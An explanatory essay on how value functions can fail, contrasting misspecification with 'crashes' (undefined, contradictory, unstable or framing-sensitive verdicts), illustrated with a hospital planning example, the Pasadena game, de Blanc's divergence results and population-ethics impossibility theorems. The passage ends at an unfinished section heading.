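# Crashing and misspecification: two kinds of failure in a value function

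## What a value function is and two ways it can fail

A value function is a rule that scores or ranks outcomes by how good they are. A health economist uses one to compare treatments, and an engineer may build one into a machine to give it a goal. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses the term differently, to mean an estimate of future reward. A value function can fail by being misspecified, which means it gives a clear but wrong answer. It can also crash, which means it gives no usable answer because it returns nothing, produces contradictory results, gives a new answer each time, or gives answers that depend on how the question is worded.

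Philosophers and AI researchers can disagree about whether crashing and misspecification are two separate failures. On one view, a crash is its own kind of failure. On another, values work only within a certain range of cases, and crashes happen when someone applies them outside that range. On a third, deflationary view, every crash is actually a misspecification. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary and an example to apply it to.

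### Terms, and a hospital

Suppose a hospital planner scores plans by patient-years of healthy life, the number of patients helped times the years each one gains. Plan A gives 10 patients 5 years each and scores 50. Plan B gives 8 patients 5 years each and scores 40. Plan C makes 20 imperfect digital copies of one dying patient, each of which runs for 10 years. If the planner counts every copy as a patient, plan C scores 200, four times as much as plan A. If the planner counts only one patient, it scores 10, a fifth as much as plan A.

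A verdict is a score for an outcome, or a ranking of one outcome against another. If each imperfect copy counts as some fraction of a patient, plan C ranks above plan A when that fraction is more than a quarter. A planner who is sure the fraction is more than a quarter, but doesn't know its exact value, can therefore rank plan C above plan A without being able to score plan C.

The planner's formula in the hospital's software is a value specification, which is the value function as somebody wrote it down or as a machine learned it. The standard is what the specification ought to match. It could be the planner's own values, her considered judgement after long reflection, or the moral truth if there is one. The choice of standard matters a good deal, because these may imply different values for plan C, and some may not determine a value for it at all.

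Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make nearly the same distinction for machine learning. Their "ideal specification" is a hypothetical description of the objective that fully matches the designer's wishes, and their "design specification" is the proxy the designer actually puts into the system. They add a "revealed specification", which is how the system behaves in use. This third term is useful because a formula can look complete on paper and still break down when the hospital's computer runs it.

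A rule may not have an output for every input. Division, for example, has no output when the divisor is zero. Mathematicians call a function with outputs for only some inputs a partial function. A completion is a rule that fills the gaps so that every case gets an output, and software often contains one that nobody thought about. If the hospital's program enters a zero wherever it finds no patient record, plan C scores 0 and drops below plan B, and the ranking doesn't show that a record was missing. A function's domain of validity is the set of cases in which its output is reliable, which may be smaller than the set in which it has an output. For example, the formula that counts copies returns 200 for plan C, but that doesn't mean the 200 is reliable.

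For rankings, the corresponding idea is an incomplete preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) states the usual requirement, completeness, which says that for any two options *A* and *B*, either *A* is better (*A* ≻ *B*), *B* is better (*B* ≻ *A*), or they are equally good (*A* ∼ *B*). A preference is incomplete when some pair satisfies none of the three. This differs from a tie, because someone who judges two options equally good has compared them and can reasonably toss a coin, whereas an incomplete preference includes no judgment about how the pair compares. Numerical scores can't represent this difference, since any two ordinary numbers are either equal or one is larger. A formula that gives every plan a number therefore ranks every pair of plans, whether or not the planner's values do.

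### A wrong verdict

Suppose that the standard treats the copies as one patient and gives plan C a score of 10. The formula was written before anyone could copy a patient. It counts every running mind with a file, so it returns 200. This is misspecification, because the formula gives a definite verdict that differs from the standard's. The error also changes the ranking. The standard ranks the plans A, B, C, but the formula ranks them C, A, B, so the planner picks the worst of the three. A smaller error, such as a score of 12 instead of 10, would not have changed her choice.

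Engineers have encountered many failures of this kind. Rudner and Toner describe a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before, and the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers discovered this after several months, during which the tool had kept producing ratings, but the wrong ones. DeepMind (2020) used "misspecification" in the same sense when it wrote that agents exploit loopholes in their objectives because of "misspecification of the intended task", not because of a flaw in the learning algorithm.

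### Four kinds of crash

If the hospital's software instead takes the number of patients from the admissions register, and the register has no rule for copies, the program has no number to multiply by 10. It stops with an error or leaves the field blank, so plan C has no score or place in the ranking, while plans A and B keep theirs. This is an undefined verdict, the kind of crash that exactly fits the idea of a partial function.

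A specification gives a contradictory verdict when it implies two incompatible answers to the same question. Suppose the hospital's written policy counts every separately running mind as a patient, but also treats anyone who continues a patient's memories and character as that same patient. As long as each body had one person, the two clauses could not conflict, and nobody had reason to notice the difference. They conflict under plan C, which ranks above plan A if the hospital counts minds (200) and below it if the hospital counts continuing patients (10).

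A set of rankings can also contain a hidden contradiction. Suppose the planner compares plans two at a time, and counts the copies when she compares plan C with plan A but not when she compares it with plan B. She then prefers A to B (50 to 40), B to C (40 to 10) and C to A (200 to 50). Each comparison looks definite, but together they form a circle, so they give her no guidance for choosing among the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences illustrates the harm with a stamp collector who has circular preferences and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for swaps she prefers however much she has already paid, which one can doubt.

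A verdict can be unstable even when no rules conflict. Suppose the hospital replaces its formula with a learned model, which scores plan C at 200 on Monday and at 10 on Thursday from the same file. Random variation in the model could cause this, but it could also happen because the people whose choices the model learned from had no verdict of their own. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain how in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A person who has to choose between options she cannot compare may pick at random, and so may reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. Her choices then look irrational in the training data, when in fact she had no way to answer "I can't compare these". Benavoli and his colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for chatbots this way, by making annotators pick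 one of two answers.

A framing-sensitive verdict depends on how a case is described. The model returns 200 when told that plan C gives twenty people ten years each, but 10 when told that it keeps one patient alive with twenty running backups. Each description may produce the same number every time, in which case the fault appears only when the wording changes and the facts stay fixed. Someone could object that the facts have not stayed fixed here, because "people" and "backups" each assume an answer to whether the copies are separate people. The objection has some force, since calling a verdict framing-sensitive assumes that both descriptions refer to the same case, and with copies of a person that may be in doubt.

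### When the standard has gaps too

So far the standard has always had an answer, but it may not always have one. The table below uses plan C to show the combinations that arise when the standard and the specification can each have an answer or be silent. "Silent" covers any of the four kinds of failure to give a usable verdict.

| | Specification gives a verdict | Specification is silent |
|---|---|---|
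| **Standard gives a verdict** | Right verdict (10 where the standard gives 10) or wrong verdict (200 where the standard gives 10) | Omission: the standard gives 10 and the formula returns nothing usable |
| **Standard is silent** | Invented verdict: the formula returns 200 and the standard has no figure for it to match | Shared silence: neither the standard nor the formula places plan C |

Misspecification, as defined above, happens only in the top left cell. An omission is a crash, but it is easy to redescribe as a misspecification, since the standard had an answer and the specification failed to carry it over. Shared silence is harder to redescribe this way. A specification that gives no verdict exactly where its standard gives none has copied the standard faithfully, so it is hard to see how any fault could be one of copying. An invented verdict fits neither definition, because the formula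 returned a usable 200 and the standard has no verdict for that 200 to differ from. People who argue about whether crashes are "really" misspecifications can easily talk past each other if they have different cells in mind.

Philosophers dispute whether a standard ever fails to rank two options, and how much the bottom row matters depends on the answer. *Incommensurable Values*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), sets out the best-known argument that this happens. In Joseph Raz's example, a person is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So the two careers are not equally good either. The same test applies to the hospital's plans. If plans A and C were tied, adding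 one patient-year to plan A, for a total of 51, would make it better than plan C. If the planner still cannot choose between them, they were not tied.

Some critics of the argument think that the options do have a definite order, which we are too ignorant to see. If so, the standard gave a verdict all along and the case belongs in the top row of the table. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. They think that one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers but that it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This case is harder to place in the table, because the standard then settles that some ranking holds without settling which. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, and concludes that there is a fourth relation, "on a par". If she is right, the standard does give a verdict,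 but one that no single number can express, and a formula that ranks plan C above plan A when they are on a par gives a wrong verdict rather than an invented one.

The choice of standard also affects which row a case belongs in. The Stanford entry on preferences distinguishes gaps that a person could close in only one way, for instance by learning more or thinking longer, from gaps that she could close in several ways and gaps that she could not close at all. Its example of a gap that cannot be closed is a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If the hospital planner has never thought about copies but would certainly arrive at 10 if she did, then her considered judgement covers plan C but her present values don't. The blank field in the software is therefore a shared silence if the standard is her present values, and an omission if the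 standard is her considered judgement.

Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary preferences have gaps. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had subjects choose among monetary gambles and paid them according to the preferences their choices implied, rather than the choices themselves. They found that 39% of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, which the experiment distinguished from indifference. The rate stayed about the same when the odds were objective, which suggests that people's tastes were imprecise, not only their beliefs about the odds. Money gambles are very different from digital copies, but they are presumably easier to rank, so people's values probably have at least as many gaps where the options are stranger.

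A value function can be right to return no answer. Andersson and Hsieh's entry mentions comparisons where the respect in question does not apply, such as whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Similarly, a hospital formula is working as it should if it returns nothing when someone enters two paintings for the lobby. That case belongs in the shared-silence cell. Plan C is different because the hospital has to do something about the patient.

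### Where the word "crash" comes from

In computing, a crash is obvious because the program stops. In discussions of value, the word comes from *Crash Space* (2015), a short story by the Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker, published in the journal *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, about people with technology that lets them adjust their own emotions. In the afterword, Bakker defined a crash space as a range of problems for which our tools "seem to fit the description" but fail to solve anything.

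The definition rests on a theory of how people understand each other. People know almost nothing about how brains work, including their own, so they use heuristics, which are shortcuts that rely on a cue instead of the mechanism behind it. They respond to a smile, for example, without knowing what the nervous system is doing. This works as long as the cue stays reliably linked to the system that produces it. In a comment reproduced in *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015), Bakker argued that social thinking is heuristic, and that heuristic thinking depends on stable backgrounds that people take for granted. In his argument, transhumanism, the project of re-engineering human beings, transforms those backgrounds and so causes social thinking to collapse. Once the links between cues and systems can vary without limit, he wrote, "the cues become useless".

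This argument shows that heuristics become unreliable if the background changes enough and they do not change with it. Its steps do not establish either condition, so they do not prove total collapse. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that a particular heuristic can fail when its background changes. In the hospital, "one body, one patient" was an excellent heuristic until somebody could copy the patient.

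Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who solicited the story for the journal, observed that guilt can restrain people only if it is at least partly outside their direct control. Someone who turns her guilt down has less guilt to stop her from turning it down further, so each reduction may make the next one easier. He extended the point to moral concepts such as individual rights, which presuppose individuals who stay separate from one another for long periods. "One person, one vote" makes sense on that assumption, but it is unclear how it would apply if a voter could divide into a million people the day before an election and merge again the day after. Plan C raises the same problem on a smaller scale, in a medical setting.

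The term reached the debate about idealized values in 2021, when Joe Carlsmith published an essay on the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. A commenter quoted Bakker's afterword and concluded that they would trust a wiser alter ego, even above themselves, as long as it stayed within human evolutionary bounds. They expected it to veer into crash space beyond those bounds.

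Bakker's crash space, however, is wider than a crash in the sense of a missing or unusable verdict, because it includes cases where the tools *seem* to fit. A planner who applies "one body, one patient" to twenty running copies may feel no hesitation. The cue is present, she gets a count, and the software prints 200. For Bakker, she is already in crash space. By the definitions given earlier, her formula has produced a wrong verdict, or an invented one if the standard doesn't cover copies, but it has not crashed.

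## The case that giving no verdict is a failure of its own kind

A more careful programmer could have prevented most of the hospital's crashes, for example by adding the missing rule for copies to the admissions register. If every crash were such an omission, it would be reasonable to call crashes misspecifications. The view that crashes are their own kind of failure therefore depends on cases where the gap is not an oversight, and decision theory and ethics have several. In some, we can prove that a rule has no output, and in others that no ranking satisfies all the rules at once.

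### A bet with no expected value

The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains this as the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of $5 − $2, or $3.

In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) described a bet for which this sum has no answer. In their Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* dollars if *n* is odd and loses that amount if *n* is even. The dollars stand for units of value, so it makes no difference how much the player cares about money.

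| First head on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

The last column gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …, whose running total settles at the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The game therefore seems to be worth 69 cents. But that figure depends on the order of addition. Suppose someone adds the same terms but follows each positive term with two negative ones:

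1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term still appears exactly once. Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it leaves

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

This is half of the original series, so the game now seems to be worth about 35 cents. Other orders give other totals. The positive terms alone sum to infinity, and the negative terms alone sum to minus infinity. Someone who wants the game to be worth $100 can add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below 100, and keep alternating forever. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total settles at 100.

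The order of the coin tosses doesn't determine the right order for the payoffs, because the player receives only one of them, and how the others are listed makes no difference to her. A wheel with one sector for each payoff, sized to match its probability, would offer the same bet in a single spin. Ordering the payoffs by size doesn't help either, because the losses have no limit, so the list would have no smallest payoff to start from. Nover and Hájek reject a privileged order, and Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, find their argument convincing. The standard definition of expected value avoids choosing an order by requiring that the sum stay finite even when one ignores the minus signs. In the Pasadena game that sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the game has no expected value.

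The older St. Petersburg game shows how giving no verdict differs from giving a wrong one. The player wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss *n*, so each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. An agent who follows the rule of maximizing expected value should pay any finite price to play, whereas Sprenger and Heesen think that most people would not pay more than $25. The rule's advice may be absurd, but it is definite enough to reject, whereas the rule gives no advice about the Pasadena game.

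### Silence, conflict or a bad question

Nover and Hájek concluded that decision theory "goes silent when we want it to speak". Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, thought the real problem was conflicting verdicts. The right description depends on what one takes the theory to include. Under the strict definition of expected value, the game has no value, so the verdict is undefined. If the theory lets an agent add the terms in any order, she can derive 69 cents, 35 cents or $100, so the verdict is contradictory. Both are crashes, but they need different repairs, since settling on one order would remove the contradiction.

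Baker holds that decision theory is right to be sensitive to the order of summation, but he thinks it fails completely on some games. His example is the Alternating St. Petersburg Game, for which he finds that the theory gives no verdict even when the order is restricted. If the game's payoffs are the St. Petersburg payoffs with alternating signs, as the name suggests, each outcome contributes +1 or −1 to the expected value. The running total in toss order is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and never converges.

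The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued that whether to play the Pasadena game is an ill-posed problem. If he is right, decision theory does not fail by giving no verdict, because the question has no proper answer. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, replied that the problem is well posed and that the existing axioms of decision theory leave its answer open.

One reason to side with them is the Altadena game, which uses the same coin as the Pasadena game but makes every payoff $1 better for the player. The Altadena game is obviously better, yet expected value cannot rank the two because neither game has one. Colyvan can still rank them while denying that either has a price, because he recommends reasoning from dominance (choosing what is better however things turn out) as well as from expected value.

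The two questions about these games belong in different cells of the earlier table. People clearly judge the Altadena game to be better than the Pasadena game, and the theory's failure to reproduce that judgement is an omission. The price of a single Pasadena game is a better candidate for shared silence, since hardly anyone has a settled judgement about whether it should be 35 cents or 69 cents.

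Vivian (2014) uses both theory and simulations to argue that the game leads to no paradox. Simulations can't settle the question. Sprenger and Heesen report that the average payoff over many simulated plays is typically close to 69 cents, which makes the game look ordinary. But in an endless run, the average will with probability one eventually take arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. A simulation of limited length will probably miss those swings.

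### Attempts to set a price

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposed a repair based on the tendency of those averages, which was to value a game by its "weak expectation". After enough plays, the average payoff is close to this number with a probability as near to 1 as one wants. The weak expectation is the natural logarithm of 2 for the Pasadena game and exactly 1 more for the Altadena game, so Altadena correctly ranks higher. When a game has an ordinary expected value, the weak expectation equals it. Easwaran notes that some games without an ordinary expected value have no weak expectation either.

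His argument for using the number on a single play is that someone who repeatedly pays slightly more than it will very probably end up behind. But a person who will play only once has no long run to average over, so she needs some other reason to care about the number. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that weak expectations may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

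Sprenger and Heesen object that too much depends on "very probably". An agent who relies on it ignores outcomes with a tiny probability. If she ignores only the worst of these, her losses are bounded but her gains are not, and the averaged game becomes infinitely good. If she ignores only the best, it becomes infinitely bad. She could ignore the best and worst evenly, but she would need a reason to do so, just as she needed a reason to add the terms in one order instead of another.

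Terrence Fine proved that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games are consistent with the standard axioms behind expected value (described in Hájek and Nover, 2008, *Complex Expectations*). These axioms restrict what a rational agent can prefer, but an agent could price the Pasadena game at a million dollars and the Altadena game at a cent without breaking any of them.

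Fine's result supports the view that a crash is its own kind of failure, because a wrong price must differ from a right one and the axioms don't supply a right one. It doesn't settle the matter, because the axioms may be incomplete. Hájek and Nover treat the result as a reason to reject the standard theory as it stands and ask for new axioms. If someone finds axioms that fix a price and deserve belief, then there was a right price all along and the old theory left it out.

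Another repair drops expected value as the basic rule. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, ranks options by stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. The Altadena game dominates the Pasadena game. On ordinary bets, the rule can come close to expected value if the agent is also uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains. In one of Tarsney's examples, an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It has higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving the two lives is above 25%, and with modest background uncertainty it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above roughly 25.2%.

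But neither a Pasadena game nor a sure $100, taken on its own, dominates the other. The game pays more than $100 only if the first head comes on toss 11 or a later odd toss, which happens about once in 1,500 games. Otherwise it pays less. The extensions philosophers have proposed rank more options, but *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) shows that they still often fail to give a ranking, even where the right one seems obvious.

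### How an undefined value spreads

An undefined value affects more than the option that obviously contains it, so the hospital planner can't ignore the Pasadena game just because nobody will offer her one. By contrast, suppose that she scores plan A at 50 and plan B at 40, but there is one chance in a thousand that things go so strangely under plan B that her formula is off by 100. The error shifts plan B's expected score by 0.001 × 100, or 0.1, to either 40.1 or 39.9, so plan A is still ahead.

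Suppose instead that the formula is undefined in the strange case. Plan B's expected score would then be 0.999 × 40 plus 0.001 times a number that does not exist. If this total were some number *v*, the planner could calculate the missing number by subtracting 39.96 from *v* and dividing by 0.001, but there is no such number. Plan B therefore has no expected score, and this would be true even if the probability of the strange case were one in a billion.

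A wrong value in an unlikely case can also change a decision. An error of a million at the same probability shifts the expected score by 1,000, more than enough to put plan B first. But the effect of any particular error shrinks in proportion to its probability, so the planner can limit the damage by showing that the case is unlikely enough. She cannot limit the damage from an undefined value this way, which seems to be a real difference between the two kinds of failure.

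The problem affects every option that has some chance of leading to an undefined value. Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* discusses the idea that an open-minded agent gives some probability to everything contingent, meaning everything that could be either true or false. If the planner is open-minded in this sense, and each of her plans could end in something like a Pasadena game, none of them has an expected score. She then can't use the rule to decide whether to treat a patient or send him home.

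She has some ways to resist. If plans A and B have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of the same strange outcome, she can compare them case by case, cancel what they share, and conclude that plan A is better. This stops working when the chances differ, because some of the undefined part is left over. She could also treat very small probabilities as zero, which gives her a number, but Sprenger and Heesen's objection applies again, since the number can depend on which improbable outcomes she ignores.

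### Agents that consider every computable world

Somebody chose the payoffs in the Pasadena game to cause trouble. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician then at Temple University, proved that a large class of idealised agents would face a similar problem without anyone designing it. These agents resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical AI system, which considers every environment a computer program could simulate.

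*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities stay above some positive computable function, so they can't shrink too quickly as the hypotheses get more complicated. The agent's utility, the number it gives each outcome, is unbounded, and its size stays above some unbounded computable function. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untested action is a sum that does not converge.

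The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. The largest output among the first n programs in a numbered list, as n grows, exceeds every computable function infinitely often. A computable function limits how fast the agent's probabilities can shrink, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility whose absolute value is at least one divided by their probability. For each of these, probability times utility is at least 1 or at most −1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

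In one respect this is worse than the Pasadena game. De Blanc's terms do not shrink to zero, so no order gives them a finite total, whereas the Pasadena terms do shrink to zero and have a finite total in a suitable order. Baker's diagnosis of the Pasadena game therefore does not apply here, because there are no conflicting finite answers to choose from.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility function that depends only on what it perceives. If the utility function has no computable upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is either undefined or plus infinity. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. An agent whose policies all scored plus infinity would have a verdict, that they are all equally good, but this wouldn't help it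 choose between them.

Each of these conditions suggests a way out. De Blanc's 2009 result does not apply to agents that care about more than their perceptions, and he called it philosophically questionable to define utility on perceptions, since people care about their friends and not only about perceiving them. He mentioned that some unbounded utility functions that no program can compute also escape the result. The agent could also consider fewer environments, as any real machine must. De Blanc thought the simplest remedy might be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sum converges.

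### Worlds with infinitely many people

Every payoff in a Pasadena game has a definite value, but the bet as a whole does not. A critic could therefore say that the value function works and that the rule for handling uncertainty is at fault. This reply fails if the world is infinite, because even a single outcome known with certainty can then lack a total value.

Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) discusses this problem for moral theories that add up the value of everything in the world. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many people whose lives are good to at least some fixed degree. The total value is then infinite, and curing one more patient doesn't increase it. A theory that compares totals therefore ranks curing her and not curing her as equal, which is a definite verdict but one that almost everyone would call wrong.

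If the universe also contains infinitely many people whose lives are bad, the theory has to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no answer. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of +1 and infinitely many have a welfare of −1. Counting them in pairs, one happy and one unhappy, keeps the total at 0. Counting two happy people for every unhappy one makes the total grow without limit, and still includes everybody eventually. The coin in the Pasadena game suggested an order, but people have no natural order. They could be counted by date of birth or by distance from some point, but the two methods can give different totals, and a person's welfare doesn't seem to matter more because she lives nearby.

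The comparison between the Pasadena and Altadena games also has a counterpart here. If every person in this universe became slightly happier, the new world would surely be better. The theory gives no total for either world, so it cannot rank the new one higher.

### Principles that contradict one another

Expected values and infinite sums fail because the arithmetic has no answer. A specification made of several principles can fail even when all the numbers are small, because the principles imply incompatible rankings. Such incompatibilities have been proved in population ethics, which compares worlds with different numbers of people.

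Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It uses four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone in a population better off while adding more people with positive welfare does not make it worse.
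- Inequality aversion: for any group with high welfare, there is a larger group with low welfare such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have a level somewhere in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two perfectly equal populations are the same size, the one in which everybody has higher welfare is better.

Made-up numbers show how they conflict. Suppose world P below is a population of the kind the quality condition describes, welfare levels of 1 to 3 count as very low, and 9,990 extra people are enough for the inequality condition.

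| World | Population |
|---|---|
| P | 10 people at welfare 100 |
| Q | the same 10 people at 101, plus 9,990 people at 1 |
| R | 10,000 people at 2 |
| S | 10,000 people at 3 |

By dominance addition, Q is at least as good as P. By inequality aversion, R is at least as good as Q. By egalitarian dominance, S is better than R. Together, these rankings imply that S is better than P. But by the quality condition, P is at least as good as S. A specification that contains all four conditions therefore implies incompatible verdicts on P and S, however carefully it is programmed.

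A formula that gives each world a number can't rank the worlds in a circle, so it has to break one of the conditions. The hospital's formula adds up welfare, so it scores the worlds at 1,000, 11,000, 20,000 and 30,000 and breaks the quality condition. A formula that uses average welfare scores them at 100, 1.1, 2 and 3. It meets the quality condition but ranks Q far below P, although the original 10 people are better off in Q and everyone added has a life worth living. Both formulas avoid the contradiction, but each gives a definite verdict that many people find wrong.

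Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that this matters for AI systems that affect people's lives, such as medical decision support. He thought that learning the objective from people would not avoid the problem. A complete ranking learned this way must still break one of the conditions, and the people who train the system will show the same conflicts when they compare cases two at a time. He was also sceptical of exchange rates between goals such as total and average welfare. A rate that seems sensible for today's population could leave average welfare with almost no influence on the ranking if the population became much larger.

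He proposed letting the system be uncertain. One version uses an incomplete ranking, and Eckersley proved that such a ranking has to leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle open. In the example, the system can't leave only the quality condition open, because accepting the three comparisons that lead from P to S forces it to conclude that S is better than P, which violates that condition.

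The other version gives each comparison a probability. Any complete and consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons in the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities is therefore 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* comparisons, at least one is 1/*n* or more.

Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the conditions, and argue for accepting the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into AI systems while people disagree so much about which condition to drop. That disagreement is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that all the conditions are true. If the standard is the moral truth, and the moral truth is consistent, then at least one of the four conditions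 is false and the specification was wrong to include it. If the standard is what a particular planner believes, and she believes all four, then the specification has copied her beliefs accurately, including the contradiction between them.

### Whether bounded values or finite worlds remove the problem

One reply to the infinite cases is that real values have limits and real worlds are finite. This works well against the Pasadena game, because if utility has upper and lower limits, every bet has an expected utility. De Blanc's sums then converge too.

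There are also independent reasons to think that utility has limits. Sprenger and Heesen repeat the economist Robert Aumann's argument that if utility had no upper limit, a rational person should be willing to give up a long and happy life for a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better and an overwhelming chance of losing everything she values. Aumann thought that no rational person would accept. Sprenger and Heesen also prove that as an averaged series of Pasadena games gets longer, people with different bounded utility functions will come to agree on a price of 69 cents for it, which is Easwaran's number. For a single game, each person's price still depends on her own utility function.

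Nover and Hájek reject the restriction to bounded utilities. Even if their case fails, a bound on utility is a substantial claim about what is good, and it can make a specification misrepresent its standard. Suppose the planner thinks every patient-year is equally valuable, however many there are already. To avoid undefined sums, her programmer replaces each total *x* with *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which can never reach 1. A plan that is sure to gain 1,000 patient-years now scores 0.5. A plan with a 40% chance of gaining a million scores just under 0.4, although by her own standard it is 400 times as good. The program no longer crashes, but it gives her a wrong verdict. If the planner's own values level off in this way, the new formula is an improvement, but the programmer would have to learn that from her, not from the arithmetic.

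Limits also help less with infinite worlds than with bets. Capping each person's welfare has no effect on the example with welfares of +1 and −1, since these are already small. Capping the total doesn't help either, because that world has no total to cap. One would have to evaluate worlds without adding up welfare.

An agent also cannot avoid undefined values by assuming that the world is finite. Cosmologists have not ruled out an infinite universe, and if the agent gives that possibility any positive probability, its expected totals become undefined again. It could set the probability to exactly zero, but then no ordinary evidence could ever raise it.

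The population theorem doesn't depend on infinity. The largest world in the example has 10,000 people, and nobody's welfare is above 101. Limiting welfare or the total score doesn't block the proof, because a bounded formula still has to rank P, Q, R and S, and any ranking breaks one of the four conditions. A strict enough limit on population size might block it, because the inequality condition requires a large enough group.

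## The case that values hold only within a domain

Capping population size would change the formula, as would bounding utilities or fixing the order of summation. Anyone who makes such a repair assumes there is a right answer for the repaired formula to match. On the view that values hold only within a domain, there may be no right answer. People formed their values in a fairly narrow range of situations, and those values may imply nothing about situations far enough outside it. Many cases would then belong in the bottom row of the earlier table, where the standard gives no answer, and new technology would keep adding more.

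Some people suspect that wrong verdicts, too, come mostly from using a value function outside its domain. The evidence for this stronger claim is much weaker.

### Morally underdefined situations

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a situation "morally underdefined" when it lies so far from the cases that shaped human morality that we aren't sure how to interpret its moral value. His favourite example is Abraham Lincoln at the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but the question of whether the president could actively prevent it had never come up, so a lawyer could accept every existing precedent and still take either side. Lincoln's predecessor had held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers to stop the southern states.

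Another of Armstrong's examples is close to plan C. Suppose engineers learn to emulate human brains, but imperfectly. This would end death and perhaps most suffering. But the emulated people might lose their memories over a year of subjective time and be left with only pictures and videos of what they had forgotten. Their personalities might change, or somebody might subtly manipulate them. He also asks how democracy should work among emulations that can reproduce, if the rules let each new entity share at most half of its "parents'" values.

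Many underdefined situations are harmless, because it matters little which way we decide. Armstrong worries about those that set a huge possible good against a huge possible harm, as the emulations do. A civilisation might also act on the repugnant conclusion and only then discover an argument against it that everyone had missed. Avoiding such outcomes could have drawbacks too, since it might take heavy-handed intervention by an AI. Armstrong asks whether we would accept a 1% increase in the risk of human extinction to avoid them.

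This argument contains a tension. If people missed an argument that would have changed everybody's mind, their considered judgement already covered the situation, and only their present opinions had a gap. If the situation stays underdefined after all possible reflection, nobody missed anything, and it is less clear why the outcome is a disaster. One answer is that the stakes depend on how far the reasonable ways of extending our values disagree. Suppose the hospital planner could extend her values to copies in two ways, neither of them the correct one, and a world full of copies is wonderful on one and horrifying on the other. If she builds that world before choosing, she may end up with the values on which it is horrifying.

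A commenter on Armstrong's argument denied that the situations are underdefined. The commenter argued that any configuration of the universe is precise, and that only our intuition about whether one configuration is better than another fails. On this view, the root problem is trying to align a machine with preferences that are not universal and often unknown.

The commenter is right that the planner could know every detail of plan C and still not know how to rank it. But if the standard is her own values, a gap in her intuitions may be a gap in the standard. The objection is stronger if the standard is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions. Even then, precise facts don't show that such a truth exists or that it ranks every pair of outcomes.

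### Concepts that split

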